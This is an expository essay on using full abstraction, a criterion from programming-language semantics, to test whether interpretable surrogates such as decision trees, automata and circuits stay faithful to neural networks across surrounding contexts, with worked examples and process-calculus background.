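# Full abstraction as a test of whether an interpretable surrogate is faithful to a neural network in every context

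## What full abstraction means and what an interpretable surrogate is

An interpretable surrogate is a simple model offered as an explanation of a neural network, such as a short decision tree, a small automaton, or a few of the network's own parts run without the rest. People use one because the network itself is too hard to read. The standard check is to run both on a set of inputs and see how closely their outputs agree. But people usually also want to use the surrogate to reason about new inputs, or about the network after an engineer has built it into a larger system, where other software supplies its inputs and acts on its outputs. Agreement on the tested inputs does not guarantee agreement in these cases.

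Programming-language theorists faced a similar question in the 1970s and arrived at full abstraction, a criterion for translations. A translation is fully abstract when any two programs behave alike in every surrounding program if and only if their translations do. No published work seems to apply this criterion directly to interpretability. The theorems are about programs, so applying each one to trained networks requires a separate argument.

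### What "faithful" means for a tree, an automaton and a circuit

Decision trees are the easiest case. *ReasonX* (2026), which describes a tool for querying explanations, shows how to fit one to a network in a few lines of code. The code trains a network on labelled data, collects the network's predictions for the same data, and fits a tree of depth at most three to those predictions instead of the true labels. The tree is a global surrogate, which the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes as an interpretable predictor that approximates the black box across all possible inputs. The idea goes back at least to 1995, when Craven and Shavlik published a method for extracting trees from trained networks. Faithfulness here is usually called fidelity, and it means that the tree's outputs match the network's.

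A surrogate's fidelity to the network is different from its accuracy about the world. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, fitted linear surrogates to networks and scored them by R², the share of variance in the network's output that the surrogate reproduces (1 is perfect). On medical insurance costs, the surrogate scored 0.92 against the network but only 0.67 against the actual costs, worse than the 0.78 of a linear model trained directly on the costs. This gap need not matter to someone who only wants to explain the network, but Eshbaugh's result on Californian house prices should matter more. The training data covered the middle 80% of the income distribution, and fidelity was about 0.65 both in that range and in the top tenth of incomes. In the bottom tenth it fell to 0.29, a drop that could not have been predicted from the 0.65.

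For networks that read sequences, the natural surrogate is an automaton, which has a finite set of states and a rule that gives the next state for each symbol. A recurrent network carries a vector of hidden activations from one symbol to the next. *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (2025) turns each vector that the network reaches into a state, finds the transitions by tracking how the vector changes after each symbol, and gives each state the network's output at that point. Two sequences that leave the network with the same vector can safely share a state, because the network will treat every continuation of them identically. *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* (Slimi, Le Gall and Lemesle, 2025) describes other methods, which cluster similar vectors or learn the automaton from queries to the network. A faithful automaton accepts exactly the strings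 that the network accepts.

Whether a surrogate appears faithful depends on which strings it is tested on. In *Learning of Tree Automata applied to Neural Language Acceptors*, da Silva and Yovine (2026) extracted a grammar from a transformer trained by another researcher to recognise balanced brackets. Nested languages need a grammar because a finite automaton cannot count how many brackets are open. The extraction returned two rules, exactly the grammar of balanced brackets. But the learning procedure used the network's answers only on well-formed strings and marked every ill-formed string as rejected, regardless of the network's answer. When da Silva and Yovine let the learner use the answers on ill-formed strings too, the network accepted in 9,535 of 12,001 such queries. The two-rule grammar rejects all of those strings. It may describe the network well enough for someone whose software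 only produces balanced brackets, but it would badly mislead someone who lets users type anything.

A circuit is a surrogate made from part of the network. Researchers treat a transformer as a graph. Its nodes are attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and MLP layers, which process each position separately. Its edges carry one node's output to another's input. GPT-2 small, which *MechRL* (2026) studies, has 144 heads and twelve MLP layers. To test a candidate circuit, *MechRL* runs the model on an input that elicits some behaviour, and replaces the value of every edge outside the circuit with its value from a run on a corrupted input that does not elicit the behaviour. If the model's next-token probabilities barely change, the circuit counts as faithful.

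*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) substitutes average activations for corrupted ones and turns the comparison into a ratio. Write m(M) for the full model's score on some task measure, m(C) for the score when only the circuit C computes normally, and m(∅) for the score when every node has its average value. With numerator and denominator both averaged over a dataset,

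faithfulness(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅)),

so a perfect circuit scores 1. In practice people settle for less. *GKnow* (2026), a study of how language models handle gender, looks for the smallest circuits that recover at least 80% of the original performance. The attraction is size: in the models of seven and eight billion parameters that it examines, a circuit of 10,000 edges is under 1% of the whole.

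Agreement on a single prompt is weak evidence of faithfulness, because a circuit can match the model there and still compute a vastly different function, as *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) argues. A claim of faithfulness therefore has to cover a population of inputs, and *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) calls a circuit ε-faithful on a distribution of prompts. Even then, the score measures only how much performance the circuit can support. According to *Slaying the Hydra* (2026), it doesn't show how much the intact model depends on the circuit, because other components may compensate when the circuit is removed.

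The claims about trees, grammars and circuits have much the same form. For symbolic descriptions of circuits, *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) defines a description as η-faithful if its output approximates the circuit's with error at most η across the inputs of a fixed task. The definition specifies a set of inputs, an output to compare and an error bound, but does not mention the system around the network.

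### Contexts, observations and equivalence

Programming language theory includes the surrounding system in its definitions. A term is any well-formed piece of program text, whether or not it can run by itself. A context, written C[ ], is a term with a hole in it, and C[P] is the result of filling the hole with the term P. An observation is anything an outside party may see of a run, such as the number it prints or whether it stops.

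Two terms can behave identically when run alone but differently in some context. If the observation is the final value of x, the terms "x := 1; x := x + 1" and "x := 2" both give 2 when run alone. The context "[ ] ∥ x := 5" runs whatever fills the hole in parallel with an instruction that sets x to 5. Assuming each assignment runs without interruption, x can end at 6 with the longer term, because the instruction can run between its two steps. With the shorter term, x can end only at 2 or 5.

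Horita, de Bakker and Rutten (1994), in *Fully Abstract Denotational Models for Nonuniform Concurrent Languages*, call such an added statement a tester and show how to construct one for any two statements that their model of the language treats as different. They also point out that recording only a statement's initial and final states is not enough to predict how it behaves alongside others. The record must leave gaps between steps where the environment might act.

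Two terms are observationally equivalent when they yield the same observations in every context of a stated class. Plotkin (1977) explains that a programmer can then substitute either term for the other in any program without affecting the program's behaviour. The class of contexts is part of the definition, and a smaller class gives a weaker equivalence.

An equivalence ≃ is a congruence for a class of contexts if P ≃ Q implies C[P] ≃ C[Q] for every context C in the class. "Leaves the same final x when run alone" is an equivalence, but the tester above shows that it is not a congruence. Observational equivalence is a congruence whenever contexts nest. Suppose P and Q agree in every context. To compare C[P] with C[Q] for any context C, place both in a further context D. Because D[C[ ]] is also a context, D[C[P]] and D[C[Q]] agree. An engineer needs congruence to replace a component without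 re-examining everything built on top of it.

### The definition of full abstraction

An encoding is a map that sends each term S of a source language to a term ⟦S⟧ of a target language. Suppose each language comes with its own equivalence. Gorla and Nestmann (2014), in *Full abstraction for expressiveness*, define the encoding as fully abstract when, for all source terms S₁ and S₂,

S₁ ≃ S₂ if and only if ⟦S₁⟧ ≃ ⟦S₂⟧.

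The ≃ on the left belongs to the source language and the ≃ on the right to the target, and they may be quite different relations. The left-to-right implication, called preservation, means that equivalent sources have equivalent images. The converse, called reflection, means that sources with equivalent images are equivalent.

In interpretability, the source terms are networks and their images are surrogates. Suppose a bank has two loan-scoring networks that no surrounding system can tell apart, and a fitting procedure gives them trees that disagree about some applicant. Preservation has failed, and at least one tree misdescribes its network. Now suppose the two networks receive equivalent trees, although one network rejects applicants the other accepts. Reflection has failed, and nobody who reads only the trees will find out. A failure of reflection is usually more dangerous for someone who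 uses a surrogate in new surroundings, because those surroundings may bring out the very difference that the surrogates omit.

The definition only compares pairs of networks with the corresponding pairs of surrogates. It does not require a network to resemble its own surrogate, and some worthless encodings satisfy it trivially, so a useful claim of full abstraction must also restrict the encoding.

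### From models of programs to translations between calculi

Horita and colleagues credit Robin Milner with first raising the problem in 1973. In *Axioms for Definability and Full Completeness*, Abramsky (2014) traces the name to a 1975 paper by Milner. The problem arose in denotational semantics, which assigns each program a mathematical object, its denotation, as its meaning. There, the right-hand side of the definition is equality of denotations, so two terms should have the same denotation exactly when no context separates them.

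Plotkin's 1977 paper showed that a reasonable model can fail to be fully abstract. The paper used a model of PCF, a small functional language, in which programs denote functions that may be undefined for some arguments. Equal denotations guaranteed equal behaviour in all contexts, so reflection held. To show that the converse fails, Plotkin wrote two terms that each take a function g of two truth values and test whether it returns true when its left argument is true and its right argument never finishes computing, true when those roles are swapped, and false when both arguments are false. If g passes all three tests, one term returns 0 and the other returns 1. Otherwise neither term returns.

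PCF evaluates one thing at a time. A PCF function g that evaluates its arguments must start with one of them, and it hangs if that one never finishes. If g ignores its arguments, it cannot return both true and false. So no PCF function passes, and no PCF context separates the two terms. But the model contains a function that does pass, now known as "parallel or", and on it the terms give 0 and 1. Their denotations therefore differ, and preservation fails. Riecke and Sandholm (1997) describe the cause of the failure as elements of the model that no program can define. Plotkin restored the match by adding limited parallel facilities to the language, which allow contexts in which the two terms behave differently.

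Milner published a fully abstract model of PCF in the same year, but he built it largely from the language's own syntax. Constructions independent of the syntax came only with game semantics in the 1990s. Abramsky, who worked on these constructions, calls full abstraction "one of the few quality filters we have" for a semantics, but admits that the search for fully abstract models had produced few obvious applications.

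By then researchers were also using the criterion to judge translations between process calculi. A process calculus is a very small programming language for systems whose parts run at the same time and exchange messages. In the π-calculus, the source of most of Gorla and Nestmann's examples, 0 is a process that does nothing and P | Q runs P and Q side by side. The process a⟨b⟩.P sends the name b along channel a and continues as P, while a(x).Q waits for a name on channel a and continues as Q with that name in place of x. When run side by side, these two processes exchange the message in one step. Other operators create private channels, copy processes or choose between them. A typical context runs another process alongside the one under study. A typical observation, called a barb, is whether a process can send anything on a given channel.

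Many such calculi exist, and people who translated one into another wanted a standard for a good translation. In 1996, Fournet and Gonthier proposed calling one calculus more expressive than another if the second has a fully abstract encoding into the first. In *On Full Abstraction*, Nestmann and Gorla compare the older denotational form of the criterion, which requires equal images, with the newer translational form, which requires equivalent ones. They think the criterion is too weak to be the only test of a translation, and say that it was never meant for that purpose.

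The translational form is the form that suits surrogates, because the target side needs its own contexts and its own equivalence. It needs contexts because a surrogate runs, and an engineer can put it inside a larger program, just like the network it stands for. It needs an equivalence because two surrogates can be written differently and still do the same thing, as when two trees split on the same features in a different order.

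### A network small enough to check by hand

Let ReLU(z) be z when z is positive and 0 otherwise, which is a common operation for a single artificial neuron. The network

f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 10)

has two such neurons. For x below 0 both give 0, and so does f. From 0 to 10 only ReLU(x) is active and f(x) = x. Above 10 both are active and f(x) = x − (x − 10) = 10. The network passes its input through and clips it at both ends.

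Its surrogate is s(x) = x. The two agree on every input from 0 to 10, so no test within that range will find an error, however large the sample. Above 10, the gap between them grows by 1 for each unit of x. At x = 12, for example, the network gives 10 and the surrogate gives 12. They also differ below zero, and at x = −3 the network gives 0 while the surrogate gives −3. The R² of s against f is exactly 1 on inputs spread evenly from 0 to 10, but −0.6 on inputs spread evenly from 0 to 20. The negative value means that always guessing the network's average output, 7.5, would predict the network better than the surrogate does.

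## Stating the claim as a map from networks to surrogates

Full abstraction is a condition on pairs of source terms, so it can't test a single tree fitted to a single network N, such as a bank's loan-scoring network. If N is the only source term, the only pair to check is N with itself. N and its tree are each equivalent to themselves, so any tree satisfies the condition, even one that approves every applicant.

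The claim must be about a method that assigns surrogates to a whole class of networks. To state it, we need a class of networks, a map that sends each network N in the class to a surrogate ⟦N⟧, and two equivalences, one for networks and one for surrogates. The class could be every network with a certain architecture, or the versions of one network saved during training. The map must return one surrogate per network, so a search that finds several circuits for the same network needs a rule for choosing among them.

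### False alarms and missed differences

The clipping network from the previous section, f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 10), and a second network, g(x) = ReLU(x), agree on inputs from 0 to 10. A method that samples each network on that range and fits a straight line gives both the surrogate s(x) = x. But a surrounding system that supplies x = 12 receives 10 from f and 12 from g. This context separates the networks even though their surrogates are identical, so reflection fails. An engineer who compared only the surrogates before replacing f with g would miss the difference.

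Preservation fails when equivalent networks receive inequivalent surrogates. For example, suppose instead that the input always comes from a sensor whose readings run from 0 to 10, so that no context separates f from g. Suppose also that a better method reads a formula off the weights, giving "limit x to between 0 and 10" for f and "replace negative x by 0" for g. Each formula describes its network exactly, but an engineer who compares them over all numbers will find that they disagree at 12. The engineer will then wrongly conclude that replacing one network with the other could change the system's behavior.

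So preservation can fail even when the surrogate isn't wrong. Here the failure comes from the two equivalences, because the engineer may test the formulas on inputs that no context can supply to the networks.

Plotkin's parallel-or causes the same kind of failure. The University of Cambridge's lecture slides *Full Abstraction* give two PCF programs that differ in only one word, the answer they return when given parallel-or. No PCF context can supply this function, which plays the role of x = 12, but the model contains it and so assigns the programs different meanings.

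Plotkin pointed out that a proof system based on such a model may be unable to prove that two programs are equivalent, even when their equivalence is fairly easy to see.

One can remove the mismatch by shrinking the target side, which for the sensor means comparing formulas only between 0 and 10, or by enlarging the source side, as Plotkin did by adding parallel facilities to PCF. For a deployed network, usually only the first option makes sense, because the second would mean installing a sensor with a wider range just to improve the explanation method's results.

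### Two correct surrogates, swapped

Suppose a class contains two loan networks. Network A approves applicants whose income is above 30,000, and network B approves applicants whose debts are below 10,000. The correct surrogates are two one-split trees, a for A and b for B. An incorrect map could assign b to A and a to B.

The new map is still fully abstract. A and B are inequivalent because they disagree about an applicant with a high income and large debts. Their new surrogates, b and a, are also inequivalent because they disagree about the same applicant. The remaining pairs each compare a network with itself, so the condition holds trivially. Yet anyone who reads the tree for A will believe that the bank looks at debts, and anyone who reads the tree for B will believe that it looks at income.

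This can happen because the definition contains no comparison between a network and its own surrogate. With ten networks, it relates 45 pairs of networks to 45 pairs of surrogates, but omits the ten comparisons between a network and its surrogate that a reader of the explanations cares about.

The swap also works in larger classes, as long as every network equivalent to A is swapped along with A, and likewise for B. If we take any correct map from yes/no classifiers to trees and exchange "approve" and "reject" at every leaf, the new map is still fully abstract, because two of the new trees agree on all applicants exactly when the old ones did. But every tree is now wrong about every applicant. A script that reads the wrong column of a classifier's output would produce this map by accident.

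Full abstraction originally came with a second result that made such mistakes harder. Plotkin proved separately that a PCF program returns a constant exactly when the program and the constant have the same denotation, and in the standard model the constant for 3 denotes the number 3. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Games, Full Abstraction and Full Completeness* (2017) calls this kind of agreement between running a program and interpreting it computational adequacy. When researchers applied full abstraction to translations between languages, the definition included no counterpart to adequacy. Van Glabbeek (2018) objects in *A Theory of Encodings and Expressiveness* that full abstraction relates classes of source terms to classes of target terms one to one but does not require a term to be equivalent to its translation.

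### How little the bare criterion demands

Gorla and Nestmann collected several maps that satisfy the definition and are useless. Their first example, which they take from Beauxis, Palamidessi and Valencia, translates Turing machines, which can run any algorithm, into finite automata, which have a fixed amount of memory. The construction starts with a list of all Turing machines and a list of all minimal finite automata, keeping only one of any that accept the same strings. The map then takes the Turing machines in order. If a machine accepts the same strings as an earlier one, the map assigns it the earlier machine's automaton. Otherwise, it assigns the first unused automaton.

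The translation then assigns two machines the same automaton exactly when they accept the same strings, so it is fully abstract. But what the automaton accepts has nothing to do with what the machine accepts. For example, the translation also assigns an automaton to a machine that recognises balanced brackets, although no finite automaton can recognise them.

The second example sends every source term to the same target term. Preservation is immediate because all the images are equal, and reflection holds if one declares all source terms equivalent. In interpretability, this would be a method that explains every network with the sentence "it computes a score", and whose defender observes only whether a score comes out. Most people would spot this problem, but it could be harder to notice when the observations are only somewhat too coarse.

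The third example works for any map. Suppose we call two networks equivalent when the map gives them the same surrogate (a relation called the kernel of the map), and call two surrogates equivalent only when they are identical. Full abstraction then reduces to the tautology that two networks have the same surrogate if and only if they have the same surrogate. A researcher would be doing this if they extracted circuits, defined "the same mechanism" as "the same extracted circuit", and then reported that the circuits capture sameness of mechanism perfectly.

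Peters and van Glabbeek (2015), in *Analysing and Comparing Encodability Criteria*, add that if a map never sends two source terms to the same target, then for any relation on the sources there is a relation on the targets that makes the map fully abstract. In the simplest case, both relations are identity, and *Theory FullAbstraction*, a file of computer-checked proofs, proves this case in one line. A method that maps each network to a unique serial number is therefore fully abstract under identity, even though the number doesn't explain the network.

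A theorem by Joachim Parrow, which Gorla and Nestmann cite, covers all of these cases. A fully abstract encoding exists if and only if the target terms form at least as many equivalence classes as the source terms.

A fully abstract encoding maps each source class to the target class that contains its members' translations. Preservation guarantees that all members of a source class land in the same target class, and reflection guarantees that different source classes land in different ones, so there must be at least as many target classes as source classes. Conversely, if there are at least as many, we can assign a different target class to each source class and translate all of the source class's terms to a single member of that target class. The proof uses behaviour only to decide which terms are equivalent.

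The theorem rules out some methods. Three yes/no features distinguish eight possible applicants, so a network that reads these features and answers yes or no can have any of 2⁸ = 256 behaviours. A tree with at most one split can have only eight, because it must always answer yes, always answer no, or repeat or reverse one of the three features. If the class of networks includes all 256 behaviours, no method that maps them to these trees can be fully abstract, because some tree must represent at least 32 behaviours that a context could tell apart.

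But the restriction disappears once the surrogates can contain any real number. The tree "approve if x is greater than t", for example, is different for each real number t. A network is a finite description plus a finite list of weights, so even with real-valued weights there are no more networks than real numbers. Parrow's theorem therefore implies that a fully abstract map exists from all networks, of any size, to trees with a single split. An unconstrained alignment map, a rule that matches a network's internal states to a surrogate's variables, allows similar tricks.

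### What the usual repairs would ask of an interpretability method

Gorla and Nestmann suggest that full abstraction results would be more informative with extra requirements, such as that the map be effective, meaning that an algorithm can compute it. This excludes their translation of Turing machines, because no algorithm can decide whether two arbitrary Turing machines accept the same strings. The requirement would exclude very little in interpretability, because any implemented method is already effective, including the one that assigns serial numbers. If the networks take images of a fixed size with finitely many pixel values, one could in principle compare two of them by running both on every image. Even the construction with the two lists could then be computed, though far too slowly to be practical.

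Compositionality asks for more. For every operator op that builds a source term out of parts, there must be a fixed target context C_op such that

⟦op(S₁, …, Sₖ)⟧ = C_op[⟦S₁⟧, …, ⟦Sₖ⟧].

One operator on networks might feed the output of one network into another. Compositionality would then require a single procedure that produces the surrogate of the combined network from the surrogates of its two parts. A method that fits a new tree of depth three to each network need not satisfy this, since running one such tree after another can easily take more than three splits. The requirement would help an engineer who assembles systems from parts, because explanations of the parts would still be useful after assembly.

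A map can be effective, compositional and fully abstract and still give incorrect explanations. One such map applies to networks built from units that compute AND, OR and NOT on yes/no inputs. (A single neuron can compute AND of two 0/1 inputs by firing when their sum exceeds 1.5, and OR by firing when it exceeds 0.5.) The map replaces every AND with OR and every OR with AND, and leaves NOT and the inputs alone. It is effective, and it is compositional because it works unit by unit. By De Morgan's laws, the surrogate's answer to any input is the opposite of the network's answer to the input with every value flipped. Two networks therefore agree on all inputs exactly when their surrogates do, so the map is fully abstract. But it explains a network that approves only applicants who meet both of two conditions as one that approves applicants who meet either.

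Operational correspondence is a condition on the steps of a run. The translation must be able to simulate every step of the source term, and every step of the translation must be part of simulating some source step. A recurrent network takes a step whenever it reads a symbol and its activations change. Its automaton would have to move to a state that stands for the new activations, and could make only moves that are part of simulating the network's steps. This excludes serial numbers, which take no steps. It doesn't exclude an automaton with its accepting and rejecting states swapped, because all its moves are still correct.

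In 2010 Gorla combined these two requirements with three others into a now widely accepted standard for valid encodings. Van Glabbeek, Goltz and colleagues (2019) state all five in *Stronger Validity Criteria for Encoding Synchrony*. Gorla wrote only about process calculi, so the right-hand column below extends his requirements to networks.

| Criterion | For process calculi | For a method that extracts surrogates |
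| --- | --- | --- |
| Compositionality | A fixed target context combines the translated parts | A fixed recipe builds a combined network's surrogate from the surrogates of its parts |
| Name invariance | Renaming channels in the source leads to a matching renaming in the translation | Renaming or reordering input features does the same to the surrogate |
| Operational correspondence | Source and translation simulate each other's steps | The surrogate follows the network from symbol to symbol |
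| Divergence reflection | The translation can run forever only if the source can | The surrogate of a text generator never runs on endlessly unless the generator can |
| Success sensitiveness | The source can reach a success signal exactly when its translation can | The surrogate can reach "approve" exactly when the network can |

Only the last criterion rules out the exchanged labels. It also rules out the swapped trees and the exchanged ANDs and ORs, if we count each pair of a network and an input as a separate source term. Unlike full abstraction, it links a term to its own translation.

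### Comparing each network with its own surrogate

One can also require that link directly, as Boudol did in 1985. His standard requires the translation to be compositional and each source term to be equivalent to its translation. It uses one equivalence that applies to both languages, whereas full abstraction uses two that may be unrelated. Boudol also required the equivalence to be a congruence for both languages. In *Musings on Encodings and Expressiveness*, van Glabbeek (2012) found the congruence requirement too strict for some recent encodings and proposed a notion of validity without it. In the simplest case, a compositional translation is valid up to an equivalence ≃ when ⟦P⟧ ≃ P for every source term P.

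For networks, suppose that ≃ is a congruence that covers networks and surrogates together. For example, N ≃ ⟦N⟧ might mean that every surrounding program in a stated class produces the same outputs with the surrogate as with the network. Full abstraction then follows in three lines:

1. Assume N ≃ ⟦N⟧ for every network N in the class.
2. If N₁ ≃ N₂, then ⟦N₁⟧ ≃ N₁ ≃ N₂ ≃ ⟦N₂⟧, which is preservation.
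3. If ⟦N₁⟧ ≃ ⟦N₂⟧, then N₁ ≃ ⟦N₁⟧ ≃ ⟦N₂⟧ ≃ N₂, which is reflection.

The proof uses only the symmetry and transitivity of ≃. The further assumption that ≃ is a congruence gives C[N] ≃ C[⟦N⟧] for every context C in the class, which allows an engineer to reason about a whole system with the surrogate in the network's place.

So if the same ≃ appears on both sides, full abstraction adds nothing to the direct comparison. But full abstraction can hold where the direct comparison fails, as the swapped trees show. Peters and van Glabbeek show that when the two given relations are equivalences, an encoding is fully abstract exactly when one can merge them into a single equivalence that also joins every source term to its translation. For the swapped trees, that merged equivalence exists and puts network A in the same class as tree b, but being in the same class doesn't mean behaving alike. With direct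 comparison, one has to say what the equivalence means before looking at the map.

When networks and surrogates each have their own contexts, full abstraction can test more than whether each surrogate matches its network in isolation. Two equivalent networks may have surrogates that pass that test but behave differently in a context available only to surrogates. This also happens with good translations, so some researchers use weak full abstraction, which considers only contexts that follow the translation's rules.

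Direct comparison also lets us rank results. If each surrogate gives the same probabilities as its network, it also gives the same labels, and in general a translation that is valid up to a finer equivalence is valid up to any coarser one. Full abstraction doesn't carry over in this way, since Gorla and Nestmann prove that changing only the source equivalence always destroys it. Suppose a map is fully abstract when "equivalent" means "the same decision for every applicant", and we relax this, for the networks only, to "the same overall approval rate". Two networks that each approve 40% of applicants, but different people, become equivalent while their trees remain inequivalent, so preservation fails. Gorla and Nestmann know of no formal way to say that one full abstraction result is better than another for the same pair of languages.

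Two well-known translations show why the ranking is useful. Both translate the synchronous π-calculus, where a sender waits until another process receives its message, into an asynchronous form, where nothing can follow a send. Both therefore have to imitate the waiting with extra messages. In Boudol's translation, a process that sends on channel x begins by sending a private channel on x, over which the receiver can reply. Honda and Tokoro's translation reverses the roles of sender and receiver, so the same process begins by waiting to receive something on x.

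Both translations satisfy all five of Gorla's criteria, but Lippert, Mennicke and colleagues distinguish them in *A Case Study on Evaluating Encodings Between Process Calculi* by comparing them under a series of equivalences. Boudol's translation is valid up to weak barbed bisimilarity, under which two processes must match each other's internal steps and be able to reach the same sends and receives. Honda and Tokoro's is not, and they had to introduce an equivalence that ignores the difference between sending and receiving before they found one under which it is valid. They suggest that one could therefore call Boudol's translation more faithful. One could likewise grade a method of extracting surrogates by the finest equivalence under which networks and surrogates still match.

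A direct comparison misses any difference that its equivalence ignores. Gorla and Nestmann describe an encoding by Nestmann and Pierce in which every term is equivalent to its translation, so full abstraction follows immediately. But the equivalence ignores divergence, so it doesn't detect that the encoding can turn a program that stops into one that runs forever.

### What full abstraction is good for

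Full abstraction is useful because it carries equations from one language to the other. Proving directly that two source terms are equivalent may require considering every possible context. If a fully abstract encoding maps the terms into a language where proofs are easier, one can prove their translations equivalent there and conclude by reflection that the originals are equivalent. Gorla and Nestmann give real examples. Sangiorgi showed in 1993 that one can translate a π-calculus in which processes send each other whole processes into one in which they send only names, and this simplifies proofs about the richer calculus. Merro and Sangiorgi used a fully abstract encoding of a dialect of the asynchronous π-calculus to replace a condition about all contexts with a comparison of individual steps.

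The same argument would be useful for networks. Suppose a company compresses a recurrent network and wants to know whether the change could affect the behavior of any surrounding system. With a fully abstract map from such networks to finite automata, the company could extract an automaton from each version and use a standard algorithm to check whether the two automata accept the same strings. If they do, reflection implies that the two versions are interchangeable. If they don't, preservation implies that the versions behave differently in some context. Weak full abstraction would help much less, because the company would have to check a form of equivalence restricted to the permitted contexts instead of ordinary automaton equivalence.

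The automata don't have to be correct to show whether two networks differ. A map with swapped surrogates still gives the right answer. But it can't be relied on to explain the difference, because under an arbitrary fully abstract map, a string that separates the two automata need not separate the two networks.

But someone first has to prove that the map is fully abstract on the whole class. For methods that try to reproduce a network's behaviour, the obvious way is to show that every automaton accepts exactly the strings its network accepts. Full abstraction then follows by the three-line argument, and the company can carry its equations across. The company would also have a proof that the automaton describes the network correctly, which is more useful to anyone who wants to read the automaton.

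## Choosing what is observed and which contexts count

Anyone who claims that a network N and its surrogate ⟦N⟧ behave alike has to specify what counts as behaviour and in which contexts. In a process calculus, the grammar determines every possible context. But a trained network's architecture and weights don't determine what software an engineer will put around it, so the person making the claim has to choose the contexts as well as the observations.

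### What the surrounding system receives

A classifier computes one number for each class, called its logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to 1, and the most probable class becomes the label. Both steps lose information. The logits (1, 2, 3) and (11, 12, 13) give the same probabilities, because adding a constant to every logit doesn't change the output of softmax. Many different sets of probabilities also give the same label. A surrogate with the same logits as the network therefore has the same labels, but a test that compares only labels also passes surrogates whose logits or probabilities differ from the network's.

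*On Neural Network Equivalence Checking using SMT Solvers* (Eleftheriadis, Kekatos and colleagues, 2022) defines several equivalences of this kind. Strict equivalence requires equal outputs on every input. Top-k equivalence requires the same k highest classes in the same order, so with k = 1 it requires only the same label. In the paper's example, one classifier outputs (0.3, 0.5, 0.2) and another outputs (0.25, 0.6, 0.15). The numbers differ, but both rank class 2 first, class 1 second and class 3 last. A surrogate that output (0.15, 0.6, 0.25) would reverse the last two classes but still give the same label.

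With language models, the observation is often sampled text. The model computes a probability for every token (a word or part of a word), and the software draws one at random. Some providers also return the logarithms of the highest probabilities, which carry more information than the tokens, as *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) points out. *You've Changed* (2025) uses text alone to check whether a provider has changed its model. It compares large samples of text from a set of prompts using a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which estimates whether two samples could come from the same distribution.

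But sampling hides the probabilities only from a context that makes few calls. A program that submits the same prompt a million times can estimate them quite well, whereas repeating a call to a classifier that returns only labels reveals nothing new.

A theorist comparing programs may observe the value each one returns or only whether it stops. McLaughlin, McKinna and Stark (2018) note in *Triangulating Context Lemmas* that quantifying over all contexts makes the equivalence independent of this choice. This is because a context can convert one kind of difference into another. For example, the context "if the answer is 3, stop, otherwise loop forever" turns a difference in value into a difference in stopping.

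The same can happen to a classifier. Suppose a bank's software sends an application to a human reviewer whenever the highest probability is below 0.55. The classifier that outputs (0.3, 0.5, 0.2) triggers a review, and the one that outputs (0.25, 0.6, 0.15) doesn't, although both predict the second class. So a claim of faithfulness based on labels is only safe if no surrounding software receives the probabilities. The observation should be what the network passes to that software.

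### When agreement on inputs is enough

Suppose a context can use the network only by submitting an input and receiving the output, and suppose the network N and the surrogate S are deterministic and keep no memory between calls. Then if N(x) = S(x) for every input x, C[N] and C[S] yield the same observations for every such context C.

The proof is by induction on the calls that C makes:

1. Before the first call, C runs only its own code, so it is in the same state in both systems and submits the same input x₁.
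2. Because N(x₁) = S(x₁), it receives the same reply, and continues in the same state.
3. If the two runs match up to the k-th call, they submit the same xₖ, receive the same reply, and match up to the next call.

The runs therefore match at every step, even if they never end. If C makes random choices, we can fix them in advance and apply the argument to each possible sequence of choices. Conversely, if N and S differ on some input x, the context that submits x and prints the reply separates them.

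For a deterministic network behind an interface, "in every context" just means "on every input". This is the simplest case of a context lemma from programming-language theory. Milner proved the original lemma for a typed functional language. Under Milner's lemma, two terms are equivalent in all contexts if they are equivalent in every context that applies them to arguments. McLaughlin and colleagues proved a version for another small typed language and checked it with the proof assistant Agda.

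Their proof is much longer than three steps because functions in such a language can take other functions as arguments, so a context can pass the term under study to a function that may do anything with it. They handle this with an intermediate relation, under which two functions match if they take matching arguments to matching results, where matching arguments need not be identical. A network takes numbers or text rather than functions, so counting calls is enough.

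The result would make contexts irrelevant to interpretability if surrogates agreed with their networks on all inputs. But a surrogate is useful because it is simpler than the network, and simplifying usually makes it disagree with the network on some inputs.

### Doubling, clipping and feedback

The same induction covers partial agreement. Suppose N and S agree on a region R. If a run of C[S] submits only inputs in R, the corresponding run of C[N] submits the same inputs and yields the same observations. We can therefore check whether the inputs stay in R by running only the surrogate, which may take far less compute than running the network.

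The clipping network f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 10) and its surrogate s(x) = x agree exactly when 0 ≤ x ≤ 10. A context that doubles the input turns them into f(2x) and s(2x), which agree only when 0 ≤ x ≤ 5. At x = 6, for example, f and s agree, but f(2x) is 10 and s(2x) is 12. A context that halves the input would instead extend the region of agreement to 0 ≤ x ≤ 20.

A context can also hide the difference completely. If the surrounding software clips the output to the range from 0 to 10, f and s become interchangeable on every input, because clipping s(x) gives f(x) and clipping f(x) changes nothing. The region of agreement therefore depends on the context as well as on the network and the surrogate, so a measurement made on the bare network may not hold after an engineer adds a preprocessing step.

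Feedback is worse, because the system generates its own inputs. Suppose a loop starts at x = 0 and replaces x with f(x) + 1 at each step. For the first eleven steps, the network and the surrogate both produce 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 11. At step 12 the network clips 11 to 10 and the loop adds 1, so x stays at 11 forever. With the surrogate, x goes to 12 and then grows without limit. An engineer who used the surrogate to check whether the loop settles down would get the wrong answer, even though the starting point and the next ten values lie inside the region of agreement. Checking the surrogate's inputs would have caught the problem, since its input at step 12 is 11, which is outside the region.

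When the surrogate and the network agree only approximately, contexts matter even if the approximation holds on all inputs, because a loop or a threshold can enlarge a small error.

### Randomness, memory and access to the weights

The induction assumed that the same input always gives the same output. Suppose instead that outputs are random and that, for any given input, N and S have the same output distribution. If each call draws its output independently, the argument still works, with "the same distribution over states" in place of "the same state".

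If calls are not independent, two models can give the same distribution on every single call and still differ in a context that makes several calls. Suppose a model answers a certain question "yes" or "no" with probability 1/2 each, independently on each call, and a copy of it runs behind a server that stores the reply to each prompt and reuses it. Any single call gives the same distribution for both. But if a program sends the question twice, the two replies match half the time with the original and always with the copy.

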